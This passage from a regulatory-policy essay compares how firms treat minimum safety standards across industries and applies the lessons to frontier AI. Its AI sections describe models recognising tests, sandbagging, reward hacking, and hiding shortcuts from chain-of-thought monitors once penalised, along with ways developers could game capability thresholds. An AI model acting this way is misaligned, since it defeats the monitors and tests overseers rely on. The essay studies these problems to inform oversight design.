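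No law in the table required the delay, and it presumably puts Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. That counts against the claim that companies never do more than they must. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or less than half a day for each week that Anthropic delays.

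The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and measures only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, not whether Anthropic will use the six weeks to make the next model safer, which was the stated purpose. The training run has not started, so there is no result to compare with the promise.

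## When a minimum becomes the target: the cases compared

Across pollution control, cars, banking, nursing homes, aviation and building, the best-supported complaint about minimum standards is that firms work on what officials measure and neglect the rest. There is much less evidence that firms cluster at the minimum, and hardly any that safer firms lower their standards towards it. In the table, "contradicted" means that the evidence points the other way, and "untested" means that nobody has the data to judge.

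| Case | Clustering | Levelling down | Serving the measure | Conformity taken as proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution permits | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested | Plants' own monthly reports |
| Air-quality monitors | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested | Satellite readings |
| Car emissions tests | Untested | Untested | Supported | Supported | Fuel records and road tests |
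| Crash ratings | Contradicted | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Crash tests and driver deaths |
| Bank capital | Contradicted | Untested | Supported | Mixed | Loan records and bank accounts |
| Nursing-home staffing | Mixed | Mixed | Supported | Untested | Comparisons between homes and states |
| Nursing-home inspection | Untested | Untested | Supported | Supported | Observation and payroll records |
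| Workplace chemical limits | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed | OSHA statements and a survey |
| Nimrod and Texas City | Untested | Untested | Supported | Mixed | Accident inquiries |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Untested | Untested | Supported | Mixed | Accident inquiries |
| Grenfell Tower | Untested | Untested | Supported | Supported | Public inquiry |
| New York hiring audits | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Supported | Website searches and a state audit |
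| Frontier AI laws | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Company announcements |

Levelling down is untested almost everywhere because researchers rarely have measurements from before a rule took effect, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is rare. The one direct test, in New Mexico and Vermont, found that well-staffed nursing homes cut staffing, but the result weakened once researchers added homes from other states.

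The three cases that contradict clustering also need careful interpretation. Crash ratings are voluntary, so that case shows only that carmakers went beyond the law to earn a good score. And a firm can do much better than the minimum requires while still choosing its own target by reference to it, as sewage works and some banks seem to do.

### The firms nobody investigates

The main objection to a comparison like this is that it relies on inquiries into disasters, which leave out firms that quietly exceed the minimum. The bias can be large. Suppose half the firms in an industry stop at the minimum, and the other half exceed it and have a quarter as many accidents. Four in five accidents will then happen at firms that stopped at the minimum, so someone who read only the inquiries would think that 80 per cent of firms did so, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

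The rows on Nimrod and Texas City, the 737 MAX, and Grenfell are in the table because people died. The finding that firms aim to satisfy what is measured does not depend on these disasters, because five other rows support it, and all five include data on many firms or places that had no disaster.

The same bias can hide bad behaviour. A firm that games a test without visibly harming anyone gets no inquiry either, and Volkswagen's software might have stayed secret without independent road tests. Overcompliance by paper mills is well documented partly because the mills must report two pollutants every month. When nobody has to report a hazard, researchers can't count how many firms exceed the minimum or fall short of it.

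The objection most weakens the claim that people take conformity as proof, because much of the evidence for that claim comes from inquiries. Court decisions offer a useful check because researchers can sample them at random.

### Judges and employers' procedures

In the decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Judges were most likely to do this when the employee had little clout or when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly.

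In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to measure how the inference related to who won. They counted only cases in which the judge either did not examine whether a procedure worked or relied on it despite strong signs that it didn't. In one New York case, company policy required an employee to report harassment first to the supervisor she accused of it. The court acknowledged this but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

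In trial courts, 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s contained at least one such inference, and by 1999 over 35 per cent did. In appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Some of the increase may have occurred because the procedures became more common, which gave judges more of them to accept.

Employees won at least something in 43 per cent of the opinions. In Krieger and colleagues' model, each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning anything, equivalent to a drop from a 43 per cent chance to about 20 per cent. The odds were only slightly lower when the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate.

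Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the link between citing a procedure and ruling for the employer held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They accept that they cannot settle the question from written opinions. Most complaints also never reach a written opinion.

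The research is good evidence that judges often treated an employer's procedure as proof of fairness, but it bears only indirectly on minimum standards. No discrimination statute in the study explicitly required employers to adopt a particular procedure, so judges were deferring to business custom.

### Meeting the rule as a defence

When an injured person sues a firm that obeyed a safety rule, American courts normally treat compliance as some evidence that the firm took reasonable care, but not as a complete defence (Geistfeld 2014, *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*). Lawyers usually trace this doctrine to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railway crossing, in which the court said that legislators could not settle in advance what care every crossing would need.

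Breaking a safety statute affects a negligence case more than obeying one does. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a firm that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. One accepted excuse is that obeying the statute would have been more dangerous.

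Critics say this asymmetry shows too little respect for regulators' expertise. Geistfeld replies that a court can defer to regulators completely and still ask for more than they did, because regulators often consider only some of the risks. Courts generally expect a manufacturer to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it should prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that regulators considered one risk from a machine, worth $60 in expected harm, and required a $50 guard. The machine also poses a second risk, worth $40, which they never considered, and an $80 guard would remove both. Because the $80 guard would prevent $100 in expected harm, a court can hold that the manufacturer should have fitted it, and this would not contradict anything the regulators decided.

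If the regulators had considered both risks and rejected a $120 guard as too expensive, Geistfeld argues that compliance should be a complete defence, though it can stop being one if circumstances change. The guard's price might fall to $90, or someone might invent a cheaper guard or discover a further $30 risk. Compliance with an old rule is therefore a weaker defence than compliance with a recent one. Courts presume that a rule is only a minimum, and a firm must prove otherwise. Geistfeld defends this presumption with the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates about a quarter of American consumer spending and has acknowledged "serious scientific deficiencies".

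Congress can override state injury law altogether. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that federal law barred all state claims over vaccine design. The same year it allowed a claim over a type of car seat belt, although federal rules had let manufacturers choose that type.

Some states give compliance more weight than the traditional doctrine does. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 285* presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the relevant part of its product met a federal or state safety standard, unless the injured person can rebut this. Texas has a similar law, and a case about a detachable seat belt in a Honda minivan shows how strong such a presumption can be. A jury found against Honda, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the injured woman had to prove that the federal standard was inadequate as well as that the belt's design was defective, as the law firm Gerstle Snelson explains.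 According to the advocacy group TCJL, the majority noted that regulators had weighed the risk of people misusing the belt before they allowed it. The dissent, which FindLaw publishes, argued that the ruling made a rebuttable presumption effectively conclusive.

In late 2023, by contrast, Pennsylvania's highest court barred manufacturers from using compliance as evidence at all in product liability cases. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2024) describes this as a minority position.

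The traditional doctrine gives firms a reason to exceed the minimum, because stopping there leaves them open to lawsuits. Before Grenfell, English building law gave the opposite incentive, because builders could cite official guidance in their defence. Legal doctrine alone doesn't show how far firms respond to either incentive.

### What the rule measures

The closer a measure is to the harm, the harder it is to score well without making people safer. The clearest comparison is between the American crash test and the European emissions test, because carmakers faced both. They could lower an emissions figure with tape and tyre pressure, but they had to build a stronger car to do well in a crash test. This comparison is fairly strong evidence, though the tests also differed in who paid for them. The same problem appeared at the Texas City refinery, where injury rates improved while leaks became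 more frequent.

An old rule doesn't obviously make firms more likely to stop at the minimum, but stopping at the minimum of an unchanged rule becomes more dangerous as knowledge of the hazard improves. The obvious comparison, between aviation's regularly updated design rules and OSHA's old chemical limits, is weak because airliners and chemical factories differ in almost every other way.

Some dangers, such as the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor and the Nimrod's fuel leaks near a hot pipe, appear only when someone looks at the whole system. Inquiries traced both in detail, so we can be fairly confident that poor judgement of the whole system contributed to the accidents. It is much less certain that requiring such a judgement makes an industry safer, because neither case allows a comparison of accident rates with and without the requirement.

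### Reasons to do more

Firms are more likely to exceed a minimum when they cannot control their results exactly. Paper mills' discharges vary, so they need a safety margin, and they stayed far below their limits. Nursing homes have more control over how many assistants they schedule, and they pay wages for every extra hour. The average Florida home was once barely above its minimum for assistants.

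These industries are too different for a comparison between them to prove much, but sewage works with more erratic discharges tended to have lower average discharges, which gives some support to the idea that plants overshoot a standard to leave a margin. Overshooting was not especially cheap for the paper mills, so the need for a margin probably mattered more there than low cost.

The evidence that firms respond to what buyers can see is stronger, because it compares two sides of the same cars. Several carmakers strengthened only the driver's side until the insurers' institute began to rate the passenger's side too. Both sides had the same makers and customers, so differences between makers or customers can't explain why one side was strengthened first. Pulp mill managers say that neighbours influence their mills too, but the statistical evidence is mixed.

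Visible quality helps only if the information is accurate. Builders who bought cladding and insulation could look at certificates, but several were misleading.

### Who checks, and when

Of these conditions, the timing of checks has the best evidence. Pollution followed a six-day cycle around monitors that sampled every sixth day, but not around daily ones. Both kinds of monitor belonged to the same programme, so other explanations are hard to find. Frequent checks are one remedy, and the research on nursing homes suggests that unpredictable inspections also help.

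In Bird and Park's simple account of why inspection timing matters, a firm compares the cost of compliance with the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If the firm knows when the inspector is coming, that chance falls to almost nothing on every other day.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that how often officials need to visit depends on what they are checking. A food company can clean its work surfaces for an inspection and neglect them afterwards, so an inspector may have to be there almost all the time. Refrigeration equipment stays in place once the company has installed it, so an occasional visit is enough. By the same reasoning, regulators need to check nursing hours more often than the structure of a car.

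Firms also notice which subjects officials check. In *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, Martinez (2026) argues that large organisations build compliance programmes mainly in areas where enforcement has been heavy, such as bribery and money laundering, and that these areas often do not match a firm's main risks. HSBC paid $1.256 billion in 2012 under an agreement to avoid prosecution over money laundering. A year after that agreement expired, the bank agreed to pay more than $100 million over fraud.

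Whether firms pay their own testers is the hardest condition to isolate. Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. But before Grenfell, a commercial certifier and a body set up by councils both issued misleading certificates. New York's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in bias audits, although employers were not its clients. Payment may well make testers more lenient, but their skill and effort could matter just as much.

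### Choosing a type of rule

To decide which type of rule suits a problem, Coglianese and Lazer ask whether officials can measure the result at reasonable cost, and whether the firms are alike and use technology that changes little.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can measure the result | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
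| Officials cannot measure it well | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

If firms are alike, officials can find one good method and require it. If firms vary but officials can measure their results, each firm can look for its own cheapest method. Management-based regulation is for problems where officials can neither specify a good method nor check the result. With contaminated meat, for example, inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and perishable meat may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat companies to work out where contamination could enter their process, set limits at those points and keep records. It added tests for salmonella and *E. coli* as a further check.

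This argument is mainly theoretical, though Coglianese and Lazer illustrate it with three American programmes. Under any of the three types of regulation, firms can meet the measure without serving its purpose. Carmakers did so under a performance standard for emissions, nursing homes under a prescriptive staffing rule, and the people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft under a requirement for a safety case.

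Management-based rules are especially vulnerable to becoming targets, because officials use them when results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may treat planning as a "paper exercise". The firm can write a good plan and skip the expensive parts if officials can judge only the plan, or write a plan that is cheap to follow if they can judge only whether the firm follows it. A Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. Such a law can work where using less would also save the factory money.

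More detailed planning requirements are easier to enforce, but they take away the flexibility that justified this approach. Some regulators compromise by putting the detail in non-binding guidance. In 2003 Coglianese and Lazer noted that firms might come to treat such guidance as binding. Much of the English building industry did so.

Someone also has to be able to tell a good plan from a poor one. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the companies' plans.

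## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has most of the conditions under which firms in other industries worked on what officials measured and neglected the rest. An AI model can also learn to do well on a test itself, a problem those industries hardly faced. The evidence on clustering and levelling down carries over much less well, because there was little of it in the first place and there are too few AI developers to repeat the studies that produced it.

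### No agreed measure of the risk

Carmakers had to build stronger cars to do well in the American crash test. Nobody has a test that tracks catastrophic AI risk as closely. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI rules in the EU, China and the United States and finds that no major framework gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical way to check that a system meets one. Aviation rules, by contrast, allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours.

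Testing alone could not show that a model meets a limit like that. After n hours without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Confirming a rate of one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers reach such figures by analysing how each part can fail. Exact mathematical checks of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

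Levy and Perl want officials to set an acceptable failure rate for a stated range of uses, and then estimate statistically whether a system meets it. This could work for their example, a car's automatic brakes. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because the method treats failures as random and does not cover people who deliberately attack or misuse the system.

Officials therefore rely on substitutes, such as the computing used in training or the score on a set of test questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Test scores can also be unreliable. In research that Levy and Perl cite, trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026)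 warns that a model could win approval with a good score on a test that was no longer informative, while its real capabilities and risks were quite different from what the score suggested. Similarly, a cladding panel of the kind used at Grenfell could earn a Class 0 rating and still burn fiercely.

### Little accident data

The worst harms from AI have not happened, so regulators cannot check their tests against them. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent likely in the first case and 60 per cent likely in the second, so it would be only weak evidence of which was true. Airliners make millions of flights a year, so even rare crashes happen often enough for investigators to learn which rules are failing.

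Smaller incidents can help. The count of leaks at the Texas City refinery, for example, could have helped if managers had acted on it. But officials have to hear about such incidents, and California's reporting rule did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Rules that age within months

Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, and a company can revise a plan to weaken it as well as to keep it current. Still, Anthropic has revised its plan far more often than OSHA has updated its chemical limits, which are decades old.

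Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Even under the most thorough schedule Homewood and colleagues suggest, outside compliance reviews take place once every 12 months.

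*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, predicts that governments will have to adjust computing thresholds and add other measures. No legislature can do this every ten weeks, so the law will probably leave much of the detail to guidance that officials can change quickly. AI developers may then come to treat that guidance as the legal standard, as the English building industry did with its own guidance.

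### A few firms, closely watched and in competition

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs. That would let a regulator station inspectors at every one, but it would make the effects of a minimum standard harder to study. The study of staffing minimums in New Mexico and Vermont covered 104 nursing homes and still could not determine whether the best-staffed homes had cut staffing towards the minimum, so five or ten AI developers would be far too few.

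Public attention may push companies to exceed the minimum, as pulp-mill managers said it did for them, but only where outsiders can see what the companies do. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety document it had apparently promised governments it would publish. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model before release. Journalists could see that the document was missing, but they could not judge the testing. Google later published a document, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Employers in New York had similarly decided that the hiring law did not cover them.

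Competition gives companies a reason to do less on safety. In Ronnen's model, the best firms respond to a minimum standard by improving further, because buyers can see quality and will pay for it. Buyers of AI can see whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly see whether it adds to catastrophic risk, and most of that harm would fall on other people. A developer that spends months on safety may therefore earn little from its customers in return. Commercial terms can add to the pressure, as in Boeing's contract with Southwest.

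Competition does not always determine how a company behaves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No minimum standard required the pause, which is too recent to show how long a company can hold back while its rivals continue.

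### Developers who test their own models

Developers run many of the tests behind their safety claims. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing as well as the company's own, but Google wrote the report and drew the conclusions.

Self-testing has a mixed record in other industries. American paper mills seem to have reported their discharges honestly, while German banks underestimated their risks where that saved them capital. A mill measures a defined substance in water, and officials can take their own sample. AI developers are more like the banks because both have to make judgements, such as how hard a developer should try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model before concluding that it isn't there.

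*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a remedy borrowed from finance, in which developers would disclose their own risk figure beside one calculated under standard rules so that outsiders could see any gap. Third parties could audit the inputs, and developers would face penalties for serious misreporting. The German research supports the idea, because a similar comparison revealed the banks' bias. The remedy would work only if someone can write standard rules for measuring AI risk, and nobody has yet done so for catastrophic risks.

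### A product that can adapt to the test

Unlike a steel beam, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested, which makes them the nearest industrial parallel to an AI model that adapts to its tests. But engineers deliberately programmed the cars to do this, whereas an AI model can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because developers train it by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well. Models can sometimes recognise tests, and Google's report discusses both this and the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms.

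Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive. In training, a model earns a reward for completing its task and loses some if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest solution earns 6 points, a forbidden shortcut earns 10, and getting caught costs 20. If p is the chance of getting caught, the shortcut pays better on average when

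10 − 20p > 6,

which means whenever p is below 20 per cent. Training then favours a model that treats the rule as an obstacle.

The firm that Bird and Park describe makes nearly the same calculation when it compares the cost of compliance with the expected penalty. But further training can make an AI model better at evading the monitor, which lowers its chance of being caught. Baum argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive.

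Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports a real example from Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

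Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during the run. If actual shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains a similar, earlier result from OpenAI, in which models under enough training pressure learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning.

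This episode is a useful analogy for regulation, with the model as the firm and the penalty as the law, but it is not evidence about how firms behave. An automatic process adjusted the model towards higher scores, whereas managers weigh fines, lawsuits, reputation and their own sense of what is right, and many paper mills stayed far below limits they could have approached. The episode does bear on the measurements a regulator would use, because a test result can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse, even if nobody at the company is trying to cheat.

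### Those who expect box-ticking

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the documents and review procedures that a rule calls for but otherwise carries on as before. The review cites Edelman's work on anti-discrimination procedures as a precedent. It favors rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Other critics put more weight on safety cases, audits or liability, all of which other industries have tried.

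Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety plans. They support the method but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice behind it. In AI safety cases, developers tend to argue, once a model is finished, that it is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case without this basis can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision people have already made.

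Nimrod's safety case failed in much this way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's thinking, and would prefer that developers focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start. Haddon-Cave gave the British armed forces similar advice, but they found it hard to follow. Defining safety cases better will not be enough if the people who write them mainly want approval.

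Outside audits address the problem of developers assessing their own work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, based on how much an auditor can verify without trusting the company. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. An AI audit at today's level would be poorly suited to catching a manipulated test like the one Celotex used to sell its insulation.

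The same proposal addresses auditors' conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. These precautions are sensible, but the body that oversaw Britain's building certifiers before the Grenfell fire trusted them too much.

Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but nursing homes improved for inspections and then went back to normal. Evaluators who stay inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, give it less opportunity to improve only for an inspection.

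Liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had met every rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts can already hold developers to reasonable practice, whatever the rest of the industry does. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although going without one was common. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. On this reasoning, developers would not be protected from liability just because the whole industry clustered at the minimum.

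The threat of liability weakens as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth, so the company has a financial reason to guard against only a tenth of the harm. American law has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm. They also cite research in which thorough governance documents reduced nuclear operators' exposure to liability. They hope that reducing liability this way will reward real care, but American judges often accepted employers' anti-discrimination procedures without checking whether they worked.

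### Those who think no minimum is worse

*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that if Britain does nothing, its citizens could face harm with limited means to defend themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that safety rules need not hold an industry back, and cites finance and environmental regulation as examples. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. His proposals, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI can speed up its own development. Support for legal minimums and support for auditing therefore overlap, because a legal minimum can require an audit.

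The industrial evidence supports this view for the least careful firms. The worst-staffed nursing homes hired more people when states raised minimum staffing levels, and random inspections in California cut injuries. The missing safety documents at AI companies also suggest that companies fail to keep voluntary promises when nobody enforces them. But the evidence does not show that having no minimum is always worse. Missouri abolished its nursing-home staffing ratio, and most of the people researchers interviewed there noticed no change.

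A minimum standard also has to reach the least careful developer to restrain it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that developers could escape to countries with weaker rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests addressing this by making access to the most advanced AI chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. The least careful developer may not be the most dangerous one, however. If the company with the most capable models is also the most careful, a small decline in its standards could matter more than a large improvement at a less careful company.

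A federal minimum standard can also become the most that states may require, if it overrides their laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill as not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. States could then have been unable to demand more, even if companies were willing to provide it.

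### A capability test, worked through

Some AI proposals are flat prohibitions, such as the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from its law. Clustering and levelling down mean much less under a prohibition, because firms either comply or break the law and have no minimum quality level to exceed or slide down to. The evidence from other industries therefore bears less directly on prohibitions. Officials still have to decide what a ban covers. The EU's ban on defeat devices led to a court case over the temperatures at which a pollution control worked, and England's ban on combustible cladding depends on a laboratory rating.

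A limit on dangerous capability falls between the two types. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can solve at least 20 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a developer tests its model on 200 of them. The table shows how each claim about minimum standards could hold in this case.

| Claim | How it could come true | Design feature that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Developers reduce hacking skill only until models score just under 20 per cent | Report exact scores to officials, and add duties in steps as scores rise |
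| Levelling down | A developer whose own limit was 10 per cent adopts the legal 20 per cent | Record limits and scores before the law starts, and make developers justify any loosening |
| Serving the measure | Developers train models to fail the known tasks, or test a weaker version than they sell | Outside evaluators keep the tasks secret, change them often and test the version on sale |
| Conformity taken as proof | Buyers and courts treat a pass as showing that the model is safe in general | Give each pass an expiry date, state what the test omits, and let officials stop a model that passed |

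Chance creates another loophole. A model that would solve 23 per cent of such tasks in the long run should fail, but on any one set of 200 it has about a 14 per cent chance of scoring below the 20 per cent limit. If the developer can try five fresh sets and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to about half. Counting every attempt would close most of this loophole. Officials could also build in a safety margin, as sewage works do, and set the pass mark at 15 per cent. The same model would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing on one try, and about a 2 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. But a model with a true rate of 16 per cent, which is within the legal limit, would fail about six times in ten. A longer test would reduce both kinds of error.

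Evidence from industry supports several of these features. Nursing homes made more effort when they could not predict inspections. Kingspan relied on fire test results for products it wasn't selling, which shows why evaluators should test the version on sale. But secret tasks may not be enough for AI, because a model might detect that it is being tested even when the tasks are new to it. European regulators now collect fuel data from cars on the road, and the AI equivalent would be to monitor how models behave in use, though for a catastrophic risk that evidence could arrive too late.

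### How well each claim transfers

The case for clustering carries over only weakly to frontier AI. Most of the industrial evidence is against clustering, and the frontier laws so far set no level of safety at which developers could cluster. A capability test like the one above would create such a level. Developers might then leave a margin, much as paper mills did, because scores vary, or they might find it easy to train a model to score just below the threshold.

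The evidence on levelling down also carries over weakly to frontier AI. The best direct evidence comes from nursing homes, which save on wages whenever they cut hours of care. An AI developer's safety work is harder to count than hours of care, and some of it, such as preventing theft of the model, also protects the developer.

The tendency to treat compliance as proof of safety partly carries over to frontier AI. Few buyers of AI can judge a safety test, just as few builders could judge a fire test, so buyers are likely to rely on a pass. But AI researchers openly debate the weaknesses of their tests, whereas the British government did not disclose its worst results on Class 0 panels. Whether officials listen to those debates may depend on how much legal weight a pass carries.

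The evidence carries over strongly to frontier AI only for the problem of firms serving the measure instead of reducing the harm. This problem appeared in industries with little else in common, often where firms knew the test in advance, ran or paid for it themselves, or could do well on it without reducing the harm. Many AI tests have all of these features, and the models themselves can also adapt to the tests. This is still a prediction about how developers would behave.
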